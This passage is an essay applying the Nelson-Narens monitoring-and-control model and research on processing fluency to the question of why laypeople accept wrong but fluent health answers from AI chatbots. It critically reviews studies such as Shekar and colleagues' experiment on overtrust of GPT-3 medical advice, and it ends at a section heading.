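# Can the Nelson-Narens model of monitoring and control predict when people miss wrong but fluent health answers from AI chatbots?

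## How readers misjudge ordinary text, and what the Nelson-Narens model predicts for chatbot answers

AI chatbots can write a wrong answer to a health question as smoothly as a right one, and a person who reads it has to decide whether to believe it, check it or ignore it. Psychologists have long studied similar decisions about a person's own memory, such as whether a student knows a word well enough to stop studying it. In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described how people monitor their own memory and use what they find to control learning and recall. Applied to chatbots, their model raises the question of whether people who accept a wrong answer fail to notice the error, or notice it and do nothing.

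Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, defined monitoring and control by the direction in which information flows between two levels. The object level is a person's own learning and remembering. The meta level is the part of the mind that holds a model of the object level and directs it. Monitoring is the flow from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the other direction. When a student feels unsure of a word and keeps studying it, the feeling is monitoring and the decision to keep studying is control. The definition doesn't specify what the information consists of. The framework has a place for the signal a person picks up when they feel sure of an answer, but it has very little on what produces that signal.

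Nelson and Narens report a few findings that bear on this gap. In one unpublished experiment, students studied 32 pairs of items until they had recalled half of the pairs correctly once and the other half five times. Three to seven weeks later they tried to recall them all. For each pair they could not recall, they said whether they had originally recalled it correctly once or five times, and how strongly they felt that they knew it. The feeling of knowing depended more on what they believed about their practice than on the practice itself. It was stronger for pairs they had recalled once but believed they had recalled five times than for pairs they had recalled five times but believed they had recalled once. This counts against the view that the feeling is a direct reading of the memory, but doesn't rule it out, since a strong memory might itself lead people to believe they had practised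 a lot.

### Inferring knowledge from cues

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, compared two accounts of how people judge what they know. In the first, for which he cited Nelson and Narens among others, people read the strength of a memory trace more or less directly. Their judgements are accurate because the same strength produces both the judgement and the later recall. In the account Koriat preferred, people have no access to the trace, so they infer what they know from cues, which can be almost anything that tends to accompany knowing.

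Koriat sorted the cues behind judgements of learning, which are people's predictions about whether they will remember an item later, into three kinds. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as how closely the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues are conditions of study, such as how often an item was presented. Mnemonic cues are the person's own experiences while studying the item, such as how familiar it feels or how quickly it comes to mind.

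If judgements are inferences from cues, their accuracy depends on how well the cues correlate with what determines the outcome. Koriat cited an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan (1997) in which participants studied related word pairs until they had recalled each one twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled each one eight times. Participants predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated pairs better. Their predictions gave more weight to whether the words were related than to how much they had practised them.

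Some of these inferences are deliberate, as when a student reasons that a list studied twice will be remembered better than a list studied once. People make others without noticing. Koriat and Helstrup, in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, compare the result to perception, because the person has a feeling of knowing but is not aware of any reasons for it. People act on such feelings. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) warned that an illusion of comprehending can be as compelling a basis for action as a real measure of comprehension. Koriat's account has since become the usual way to fill the gap in the 1990 model. Schulz, in a 2026 paper in *Memory & Cognition*, takes from Nelson and Narens the claim that monitoring informs control, and from Koriat the explanation of how people form the judgements.

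The cue that matters most for chatbots is processing ease, the experience that something is easy to take in. Ease is a useful guide to one's own memory. Koriat (2008) had 20 students study 60 randomly matched word pairs three times at their own pace. The less time a student spent on a pair in the last round, the more likely that student was to recall it. The average gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −.24. Researchers also use gamma to measure discrimination, which is how well people's judgements separate right answers from wrong ones, or items they will recall from items they will not. In a second experiment, 30 students went through a list repeatedly, dropping each pair once they had recalled it. On a final test they remembered 79.0% of the pairs that had taken one or two presentations and 70.3% of those that had taken three or more, even though they had gone longer without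 seeing the quickly learned pairs. In a third experiment, students also predicted their recall, and they predicted better recall for the pairs on which they had spent less time. Shorter study time did go with better recall, and the correlation strengthened with practice, reaching −.58 by the fourth round.

Koriat and Helstrup add that correct answers usually come to mind faster than incorrect ones. People who trust answers that come to mind easily will therefore be right more often than not, as long as the ease comes from their own knowledge.

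Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) found conditions in which ease misleads people. Their participants answered general-knowledge questions and estimated, for each answer, how likely they were to recall it in a later free-recall test. The faster they had produced an answer, the surer they were that they would recall it, but they recalled the quick answers less often than the slow ones. Ease was a good sign of how readily the question brought the answer to mind, but in the later test they had to recall the answers without seeing the questions.

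That experiment concerned predictions of memory. An experiment by Kelley and Lindsay (1993), which Koriat and Helstrup describe, comes closer to testing how people judge whether an answer is true. Prior exposure made certain answers to general-knowledge questions come to mind faster, and people's confidence in those answers rose with the speed, even when the answers were wrong. Participants took the ease created by the exposure as a sign that they knew the answer.

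Text and speech that somebody else has prepared can have a similar effect. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) showed students a 22-minute video lecture in which the same instructor spoke either firmly or hesitantly, and asked them to predict their test scores. A later study by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, reported the result stated in its title. But according to Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, a smooth delivery can also change how much students learn, in which case their extra confidence is partly justified.

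### The illusion of knowing

A reader of a wrong health answer has to notice the error, not just predict their own recall. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) studied how often people notice errors in short expository texts, and they made the errors about as obvious as possible.

The research began with two unpublished studies. In the first, 24 people read a 1,600-word introduction to a problem in visual perception, in which a late passage contradicted something implied by the earlier text. Of these readers, 92% said they were fairly or very certain that they understood that passage. In the second study, the researchers told readers that some versions of the text were hard, so that nobody would be embarrassed to admit confusion. Even so, 95% were confident about the contradictory passage. When interviewed afterwards, none of them said they had noticed the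 problem and let it pass. The interviews are relevant to chatbot answers because a reader who notices an error but says nothing looks the same to an observer as one who misses it.

In the main experiment, 94 psychology students each read three texts, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. Two of the three texts ended with two adjacent sentences that contradicted each other. In the media text, for example, one sentence explained why voters' opinions changed erratically, and the next used the same explanation for why they were stable. Students were told to look for contradictions, and an experimenter walked them through a practice text that contained two. They wrote down the numbers of any contradictory sentences with an explanation, then rated how well they had understood the text from 1 to 4. They had unlimited time and could see the text throughout.

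Half the students read a single paragraph, and the other half read the same paragraph after two introductory ones. One version of the contradicting sentence presented the false claim as already established ("this stability"). The other presented it as new information at the end of an otherwise consistent sentence. Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction and still gave a rating of 3 or 4.

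| Length of text | Contradicting claim worded as | Students who missed it | Missed it and rated understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | already established | 5 of 47 | 3 |
| One paragraph | new | 15 of 47 | 7 |
| Three paragraphs | already established | 17 of 47 | 11 |
| Three paragraphs | new | 29 of 47 | 24 |

In the hardest condition, most students missed a contradiction between neighbouring sentences that they had been told to find, and most of those who missed it thought they had understood the text well. Their ratings of their own understanding were almost no help in telling who had missed it, since 24 of the 29 students who missed it gave a rating of 3 or 4, as did 16 of the 18 who found it. Longer texts seem to have made students both more likely to miss the contradiction and more likely to be confident when they did. About three quarters of the misses in three-paragraph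 texts came with a high rating, compared with half in one-paragraph texts.

Students with more to read did not seem to apply a stricter standard for what counts as a contradiction. A stricter standard should have produced fewer false alarms, but among texts without contradictions, students reported one in 17% of the short texts and 30% of the long ones. Because long texts have more sentences that students could wrongly flag, the researchers also counted only false alarms about the last two sentences. Those rates were 15% for short texts and 19% for long ones.

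Their explanation is that readers try to make the text coherent. When a sentence refers back to something as established, the reader looks for the earlier statement and notices the mismatch. If the sentence presents the claim as new, the reader has no earlier statement to look for, so they connect it to the nearest convenient part of the text and move on. Introductory paragraphs give them more places to connect it.

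This explains why readers missed the contradiction, but not why they were confident. To explain the confidence, Glenberg and colleagues proposed that readers do not actively check their understanding. Readers assume they understand until they notice an error signal, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a failed attempt to connect two statements. This assumption takes almost no effort and is usually right, but it leaves readers confident that they understand any text that triggers no such signal. Glenberg and colleagues proposed the idea after seeing the data, and the experiment did not test it directly, but it fits the finding that readers who missed the contradiction were about as confident as those who caught it.

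Readers can also mistake familiarity with a subject for understanding of a text. *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1987) concluded that readers, when asked how much they have learned from a particular text, probably judge how familiar they are with the general subject. A person who has lived with high blood pressure for ten years might therefore think they understand an answer about blood pressure drugs just because the subject is familiar.

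The students in 1982 could have detected the error by comparing it with the previous sentence. Chatbot readers often can't do this, because a wrong health answer is usually consistent with itself. The fact it contradicts is outside the answer, and the reader may not know it.

### From better monitoring to better scores

Poor monitoring does harm only if people would have acted differently on better information, and for a long time there was little evidence that they would. Begg, Martin and Needham (1992) even found higher test scores in a group that monitored its learning less accurately, and concluded that monitoring contributes nothing of value to memory. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003), in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, pointed out that this conclusion did not follow, because monitoring can help only people who are free to act on it. Begg and colleagues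 had fixed the study time for every item, so their participants could not use what they knew about their own gaps.

They therefore designed an experiment in which people could. They randomly assigned 66 students to three groups, and every student read the same six encyclopedia texts of 1,100 to 1,600 words. One group wrote five keywords for each text immediately after reading it. A second group wrote keywords for each text only after reading all six, working from the titles. The third group wrote none. All the students then rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 7, and answered six questions on each. They learned their total score but not which texts they had done badly on. They then chose which texts to read again, from none to all six, reread them, and took a second test with twelve questions per text, half of them new.

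The delay was meant to change the cues students used to judge their understanding. Immediately after reading, much of a text is still active in the mind whether or not the reader has understood it, so keywords come easily for every text and that ease is a poor sign of understanding. After another hour of reading, students can still find keywords for the texts they understood but struggle with the others. That difficulty is a useful cue because the test will make the same demand on them. Dunlosky and Nelson (1994), in *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning...*, had found something similar with word pairs. Their students remembered 59% of the pairs when they formed a mental image of the two words together, and 25% when they repeated the words aloud. In earlier experiments, people who judged each pair straight after studying it had not anticipated this difference, but students who waited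 at least half a minute before judging did.

The first step is monitoring. Thiede and colleagues calculated, for each student, the correlation between comprehension ratings and first-test scores across the six texts. All three groups judged their comprehension better than chance, and the group that wrote keywords after a delay did substantially better than the other two. The groups' average scores on this first test were about equal. Writing keywords late helped students recognize which texts they did not understand, but did not measurably improve their knowledge of the texts.

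For control, the table gives the correlation between a student's ratings and their decisions to reread. A strongly negative correlation means that the student reread the texts they had rated as poorly understood. The table also gives test scores for the texts that students chose to reread and for those they did not.

| Group | Gamma between rating and choice to reread | First test: chosen texts | First test: other texts | Second test: chosen texts | Second test: other texts |
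|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed keywords | −.79 | 27% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Immediate keywords | −.35 | 43% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| No keywords | −.36 | 44% | 55% | 57% | 60% |

Students who wrote keywords after a delay chose to reread the texts they had failed on. Students who wrote keywords immediately chose texts on which they had scored 43% and passed over texts on which they had scored 49%, which is not much better than choosing at random. All three groups reread about the same number of texts, between two and three on average, so the groups differed in which texts they chose.

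On the second test, the delayed-keyword group scored highest on both the old questions (69%, against 53% for immediate keywords and 56% for none) and the new ones (66%, against 51% and 55%). Nearly all of the group's gain came from the texts its members had reread.

This is the clearest test with text of the whole sequence from monitoring through control to result, but it has limits. Texts picked for their low scores tend to score higher on a second test, and texts with high scores tend to score lower, so some of the rise from 27% to 71% and some of the fall from 78% to 67% would be expected anyway. That cannot explain why one randomly assigned group ended up ahead overall. A more serious limit is that the researchers manipulated only the timing of the keywords and inferred the links in between from differences between the groups at each step. Delayed keywords might have helped the rereading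 in some other way, such as by giving students a better idea of what to look for. The more recent *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* cites this experiment, along with others by Tullis and Benjamin (2012) and Dunlosky and colleagues (2021), as evidence that people who monitor better make better choices about what to restudy.

Rereading helped these students because the encyclopedia was right. Someone who rereads a wrong chatbot answer will only see the same error again, and will probably read it more easily than the first time. For that reader, useful control means checking another source.

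### Five predictions for chatbot answers

The predictions below are this reference's own. They combine Nelson and Narens's model, which was about people's own memories, with Koriat's account of cues and the experiments on text. They assume that people judge a chatbot's answer, and act on that judgement, in much the same way that students judge and act on their own learning. None of these researchers set out to defend that assumption, and if the predictions fail, it could be one reason.

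1. Confidence follows ease of reading even when accuracy does not. If people infer correctness from cues and ease is a cue they have good reason to trust, a fluent answer, meaning one that is well formed and easy to read, should make them confident whether it is true or false, and chatbots can write both kinds equally well. An experimenter can test this by giving readers right and wrong answers that read equally smoothly, and by giving them the same content in easier and harder wording. Two results would count against the prediction. Readers might be clearly more confident in the right answers although the two kinds are equally easy to read, or a change in ease might leave their confidence where it was. The second result is a live possibility. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) argued that the laboratory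 effects come from highly contrived differences in how easy a text is to perceive, and that it was unfounded to expect them to impair study in ordinary settings.

2. Readers catch errors only where they already hold knowledge that conflicts with them. This follows from the idea that readers assume all is well until an error signal arrives. A false statement about a drug dose sends no such signal to a person who has no idea what the dose should be. The prediction fails if people who know nothing about a topic still reject wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. The comparison with right answers is necessary, because a reader who distrusts everything will reject plenty of wrong answers without having detected anything. Knowledge is necessary here but need not be enough. The students in 1982 had the conflicting sentence in front of them and often missed it, so an expert who overlooks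 an error does not refute the prediction. Nor does knowledge guarantee a good sense of one's own reliability. Glenberg and Epstein, in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, tested students of physics and music theory on texts from both fields, and found that the more expertise students had in a field, the less closely their confidence tracked their performance within it.

3. People check the answers they doubt and leave the rest. In the 1990 model a learner keeps studying an item until it seems to have reached the level they are aiming for, and then stops. The stopping depends on how the item seems. Nelson and Narens report that students with instructions to study each item until they were sure of recalling it later recalled 49%. Put a chatbot's answer in place of the item, and in place of the target put the acceptance threshold, which is how good an answer must seem before a person accepts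 it. A reader should then look further when an answer seems doubtful and stop when it seems fine. Wrong answers that read well would then escape checking altogether. It would count against the prediction if people checked confident and doubtful answers at the same rate, or if they said that they doubted an answer and took it anyway when checking was easy.

The condition about easy checking comes from research on study time. In a review by Son and Metcalfe (2000), which Koriat and Helstrup summarise, learners preferred the harder material in 35 of 46 experimental conditions. The exceptions were learners under heavy time pressure or with an easy goal, such as recalling ten pairs out of thirty, who turned to the easier items. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) argued that the model behind this prediction, in which people work to close the gap between their current and desired levels of learning, cannot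 account for newer data. In experiments by Metcalfe and colleagues, people studied the easiest items first and spent the most time on items of medium difficulty. A reader in a hurry might likewise leave the most doubtful answers unchecked because they seem too much trouble to sort out.

4. Better monitoring leads to better checking and better decisions. This carries the keyword experiment over to chatbots. Anything that helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones should shift their checking towards the wrong ones, and they should end up accepting fewer of them without rejecting more of the right ones. To test it, experimenters have to measure all three steps, and readers must be free to check, since the lesson of the 1992 study is that monitoring looks useless when people cannot act on it. The prediction is in trouble if readers become better at telling right from wrong and go on checking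 and deciding as before. Decisions that improve while monitoring stays the same would be a problem of a different sort. They would not show that monitoring is useless, but they would show that the improvement came by another route, for example from a rule that makes everyone check everything.

5. Changing the stakes or the costs moves the acceptance threshold but leaves discrimination as it was. Of the five this is the nearest to something Nelson and Narens wrote. They suggested that rewards and penalties might affect how sure a person has to be before giving an answer, and they reported that marijuana made people give more wrong answers in a recall test without changing how many they got right. Koriat and Goldsmith later built a model of this threshold, which Koriat and Helstrup describe. When people could choose whether to answer, their choice followed their confidence almost perfectly,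 with correlations of .95 or more, even when the confidence was a poor guide to the truth. A high penalty for errors made them more cautious. They gave fewer wrong answers and also held back more correct ones.

Suppose a reader sees ten health answers, six of them right. Their confidence in the right ones is 95, 90, 85, 75, 65 and 55 out of 100, and in the wrong ones 88, 72, 60 and 40. If they accept every answer above 70, they accept four right answers and two wrong ones. If the answers are about their child's medicine and they accept only those above 80, they accept three right answers and one wrong one. Overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, has fallen, and underreliance, which is rejecting right advice, has risen. But their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has not changed, because the ten scores are in the same order. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with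 a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 17 of these pairs and the wrong answer in 7, so gamma is (17 − 7) / 24, or about .42, in both cases.

The prediction would be wrong if higher stakes led people who had only the text to reject more of the wrong answers but no more of the right ones. People with more to lose may also look things up, which can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An experiment on stakes therefore tests this prediction only if readers have no other source to consult, or if the experimenters record their judgements before they consult one.

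## Experiment: laypeople rate answers from doctors and from an AI

One study comes close to testing the first prediction, that confidence follows ease of reading. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed laypeople accurate AI answers, inaccurate AI answers and doctors' answers to real patients' questions. The researchers concluded that people trust inaccurate AI answers about as much as they trust doctors. The ratings support that conclusion, but it is much less clear how wrong the inaccurate answers were.

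### The answers and the physicians who sorted them

The researchers took 150 anonymous questions, and the doctors' replies to them, from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer questions from the public. The questions came in equal numbers from six areas of medicine, including symptoms, medications and surgery. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, then answered each question once at its default settings.

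One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no. The usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air from around the lung through a tube. Lung reduction is an elective operation for a different condition. GPT-3 said only that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who didn't already know what causes the condition would see no sign of a problem in that answer.

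Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco rated the accuracy of every GPT-3 answer. A "yes" was worth 3 points, a "maybe" 2 and a "no" 1, so the four ratings could total at most 12. The 84 answers with 10 points or more counted as high accuracy, and the other 66 counted as low accuracy.

The researchers chose 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 doctors' answers. They recruited three groups of 100 people, one for each experiment, through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 98, 96 and 100 after attention checks. Each person read ten question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from the 90, which gave about 300 ratings for each kind of answer in each experiment. The first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. The second judged the quality of the answers without knowing the source. The third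 judged quality after reading a randomly assigned label that gave the source as a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with help from an AI.

### Ease and trust

These are the averages from the second experiment. All the ratings except validity, which was a yes-or-no question, run from 1 to 5.

| Question | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand the response | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
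| Is this a valid response? (yes) | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| It is trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| It is complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would you follow the advice? | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would you need to search for more information? | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would you seek medical attention? | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

In their main text, Shekar and colleagues report that accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, and that inaccurate AI answers did not differ significantly from doctors' answers on any of the three. The first prediction depends on the comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers, which the researchers report only in their supplementary tables. They found no significant difference in validity (p = .12), trust (p = .16) or completeness (p = .18). For the last three questions in the table,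 an overall test found no significant difference among the three kinds of answer, so the researchers did not compare them in pairs.

Readers found accurate and inaccurate AI answers about equally easy to understand, and both easier than the doctors' answers. Their scores for Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence and word length that gives easier text a higher score, did not differ significantly. The averages were 20.8 for accurate AI answers, 30.4 for inaccurate ones and 24.6 for doctors' answers. But scores varied so widely within each group of 30 that the test would probably have missed a gap of less than about 15 points. The formula also doesn't measure whether a text is coherent. One of the doctors' replies opens with "2 difficulties with: this question", and another contains several misspellings and an unclosed bracket. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI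 generated medical advice* pointed out that doctors post on such forums voluntarily and were probably trying to be useful, not to write the best answer they could.

The results support the first prediction reasonably well. Readers found the accurate and inaccurate AI answers about equally easy to understand and trusted them almost equally, with a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The results for the doctors' answers also fit the prediction. Physicians rated these answers at least as accurate as GPT-3's, yet laypeople found them harder to understand and called them valid least often.

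The study only compares groups of answers. The researchers did not make the same answer easier or harder to read, and the doctors' posts differed from GPT-3's in tone and tidiness as well as in ease. The researchers also do not report whether people put more trust in the particular answers they found easier. Ratings of understanding do not quite measure processing ease either. The students who missed contradictions in Glenberg's experiments also gave high ratings of understanding.

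### How well readers told accurate from inaccurate

The difference in validity ratings wasn't significant, but it may still be real. Its p-value would have been about .06 without the correction for multiple comparisons, which doubled it. The direction was also consistent: readers rated accurate answers higher on validity, trust, completeness and willingness to follow, and felt less need to search for more information. It is therefore worth estimating how much discrimination the validity judgements imply.

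Suppose that every answer gives its reader some impression of quality, and that the reader calls the answer valid if the impression is above their acceptance threshold. Impressions vary from one answer to the next in a bell curve, and the curve for accurate answers sits somewhat higher than the curve for inaccurate ones. The distance between the middles of the two curves, in standard deviations, is a measure of discrimination that psychologists call d′ ("d prime"). If readers accept 95% of accurate answers, the threshold must lie 1.64 standard deviations below the middle of the accurate curve. If they accept 87% of inaccurate answers, it lies 1.13 below the middle of the inaccurate curve. So

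d′ = 1.64 − 1.13 ≈ 0.5.

A d′ of zero would mean that readers could not tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. At 0.5 the curves overlap heavily, and even a reader with a threshold halfway between their peaks would accept about 60% of the accurate answers and 40% of the inaccurate ones.

These readers' threshold for rejecting an answer was so low that the answer had to seem more than one standard deviation worse than a typical inaccurate one. If half of the answers are accurate, a person who accepts 95% of the accurate ones and 87% of the inaccurate ones is right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who calls every answer valid.

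Gamma makes readers look better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, because it ignores ties. For a random pair of one accurate and one inaccurate answer, the chance that readers call only the accurate one valid is .95 × .13, or about 12%. The chance that they call only the inaccurate one valid is .05 × .87, or about 4%. Dividing the difference between these two chances by their sum gives a gamma of .48. In the other 83% of pairs, which gamma leaves out, readers give both answers the same verdict, nearly always "valid".

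Both calculations are illustrations based on pooled percentages, and Shekar and colleagues did not make them. Pooling people who have different thresholds tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for each person. But d′ could also look too large, because GPT-3 answered each question only once. The accurate and inaccurate answers therefore belong to different questions, and some of the apparent discrimination could come from people being warier about certain subjects.

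The third experiment gives some reason to think the small difference is real. A new group of readers again judged accurate AI answers valid 95% or 96% of the time under all three labels, compared with 86% to 90% for inaccurate ones. These rates give a d′ between 0.4 and 0.7.

The labels had little effect on these verdicts, but they affected trust. Readers rated the trustworthiness of accurate AI answers at 4.55 when they believed a doctor had written them, and at 4.10 with either the AI label or the mixed one. For inaccurate AI answers, the ratings did not differ significantly: 4.09 with the doctor label, 3.93 with the AI label and 4.01 with the mixed one. The researchers suggest that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other. They may be right, but they report no test of whether the label had a larger effect on accurate answers than on inaccurate ones, and only about a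 third of the 100 participants saw each label. Willingness to follow the advice did not change significantly with the label for any kind of answer.

The low threshold may reflect the conditions of the experiment, so it should not be treated as a fixed trait of the readers. They faced no penalty for accepting a wrong answer and had no particular reason to expect many. The word "valid" may have lowered the threshold further, because a person could reasonably call a reply valid for addressing the question, without having any view on whether its medical content is correct.

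### Guessing who wrote the answer

The second and third experiments did not ask people how sure they were of their verdicts. People rated how trustworthy an answer was, which is different from estimating the chance that their own "yes" was correct, so these ratings cannot show whether they knew when their judgement had failed. The first experiment collected both a verdict and confidence in it, and is the study's only strict measure of monitoring, but the verdict was about who wrote the answer rather than whether it was correct.

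People guessed the source correctly for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the inaccurate ones, which is about what they would have achieved by tossing a coin. Their confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong:

| Source of the answer | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Inaccurate AI | 3.94 | 4.02 |
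| Doctors | 3.94 | 3.98 |

The match between the two columns is weaker evidence of poor monitoring than it looks. If people can't tell who wrote an answer, their correct guesses are mostly luck, and they have no reason to be more confident in those than in their wrong ones. The stronger evidence is that people who were in effect guessing rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5, so they did not realise how little they had to go on.

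None of this measures how well people judge whether medical answers are accurate. A nurse might spot a dangerous dose without knowing who wrote the answer. Someone who correctly identified GPT-3 as the author would have learned little about accuracy, since the physicians rated 56% of its answers as accurate and 44% as not. A reader may recognise an author from style but needs medical knowledge to recognise a false claim.

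Later work on authorship is mostly consistent with this result. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) asked 252 adults in the UK to judge whether replies about diabetes or back pain were written by physicians on Reddit or by GPT-3.5. Half of the participants first received training with annotated examples of AI text. Half had the condition or lived with someone who did. Neither the training nor the experience detectably affected their accuracy, and their explanations showed that they relied on unreliable signals in the text. An earlier study by Nov and colleagues, cited in the paper, found higher accuracy, at about 65%.

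*Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification* (2026) reports a far lower rate. Of 344 people who read AI-generated material about childhood asthma, 7.3% recognised it as AI-generated, while 80.6% of the 175 who read a text by experts correctly attributed it to experts. Medical professionals did no better than patients' families. Readers may have done well on the expert text more because they assume people write health leaflets than because they can recognise expert writing.

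### How wrong were the inaccurate answers?

The study's biggest weakness is the label "low accuracy". Under the physicians' instructions, "maybe" meant that the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scores 9 points and counts as low accuracy, although none of the four physicians said it contained an error. The "high accuracy" label has a smaller problem. Shekar and colleagues write that a high-accuracy answer had no "no" ratings, but three "yes" ratings and one "no" add up to 10 points, which is enough to qualify under their scoring rule. If both groups were mixed, there was less difference in accuracy for readers to detect.

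The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, and the researchers later tested whether this affected the ratings. Three of the original four physicians rated the doctors' answers as well, and six other physicians rated both kinds of answers without knowing the source. Three physicians rated each answer, so the maximum score was 9.

| Average accuracy score out of 9 | GPT-3 answers | Doctors' answers |
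|---|---|---|
| Physicians who knew the source | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Physicians who did not | 8.1 | 8.2 |

It looks as if physicians marked answers down because an AI had written them. The second group consisted of different physicians, who might have been more lenient, but then the doctors' answers should have gained about as much as GPT-3's, and they hardly gained at all. An average of 8.1 amounts to about one "maybe" among three ratings, far from what it would be if nearly half the answers were bad.

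The researchers treat this as evidence of bias among experts, but it also affects their main conclusion. They sorted the answers using the harsher ratings from physicians who knew the source. Physicians who didn't know the source might well have rated some of the 30 "inaccurate" answers as accurate. Laypeople called 87% of these answers valid, and part of what looks like overreliance may have been reasonable judgement. The study is therefore a weaker test of the first prediction than its title suggests, because some of the answers may not have contained errors for readers to miss. Plainer errors may be easier to catch. *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 survey of 115 people, found much lower trust in inaccurate chatbot advice.

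The claims about behaviour also need care. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, the project page for the study, repeats the conclusion that participants showed a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek medical attention they did not need. But the physicians rated how accurate, complete and definite each answer was, and were not asked about harm or whether a patient needed to see a doctor. Participants said they would probably follow the inaccurate answers (3.85), but they were just as inclined to search for more information (3.88), which might keep them from acting on the error.

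The participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves, and the items about what they would do next began with an instruction to imagine that they were asking their own doctor. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to what people do with advice they know comes from a chatbot. Real patients might know more about their condition and care more about the answer. They might also be more frightened, and it is hard to say how that would affect their responses.

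Finally, the answers averaged only 40 to 47 words. Chatbots now usually write much more and answer follow-up questions. Glenberg's students missed more contradictions in longer texts, so results from short answers may understate how hard it is to notice errors.

### Newer models

GPT-3 is several generations behind the models people use now. Shekar and colleagues argued that their findings would carry over to newer models because these have similar designs and still produce made-up claims. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people encounter wrong answers less often, but that doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot.

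There seems to be no direct replication with a recent model. The closest follow-up is a small part of *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026). Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, without knowing which model had written which. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate. They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate, so they showed some sensitivity to quality. But the physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for each model. With so few errors to find, the experiment provides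 little evidence about whether laypeople would have found them.

Other studies have also found a preference for AI answers over doctors', though not consistently. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from 2026, found that people often judged AI answers more complete or more helpful than physicians', especially for general questions. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), a panel of patients saw no significant difference in trustworthiness between a chatbot's answers and physicians' when the messages were about patient education. For messages about medical decisions, 49% of the ratings of the chatbot's answers were in the two lowest categories of trust, compared with 7% for the physicians'.

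Experiments outside medicine avoid the trouble with the accuracy labels, because they can use questions with definite answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. When participants got no feedback on their answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. The researchers chose hard questions, which a separate group of students answered correctly only 47% of the time. Arguing for the correct answer made an assistant more persuasive only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. Patients are usually closer to the group without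 feedback, since they rarely find out quickly and reliably whether a health answer was right.

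## Experiment: 115 people judge chatbot advice with plain errors

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron gave readers much cruder errors than GPT-3's. The 115 participants, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, three on each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, recurring heartburn, and a child with a high fever.

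The researchers asked an AI service, Genspark, to write the conversations, so the errors did not come from real use. They had it vary the accuracy of the advice, its tone and whether it carried a disclaimer. This produced ten accurate answers and five inaccurate ones, one for each problem. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed that the advice was accurate, that the chatbot sounded confident, that they would follow the advice, and that they would seek a second opinion.

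Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers as accurate or not by comparing them with standard medical knowledge, and no clinician checked their labels. The lack of a check probably matters more for the answers labelled accurate than for the crude errors. Thirty per cent of participants rejected one of the answers labelled accurate about the feverish child, and they may have been too suspicious or spotted a real flaw.

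### How well people told right from wrong

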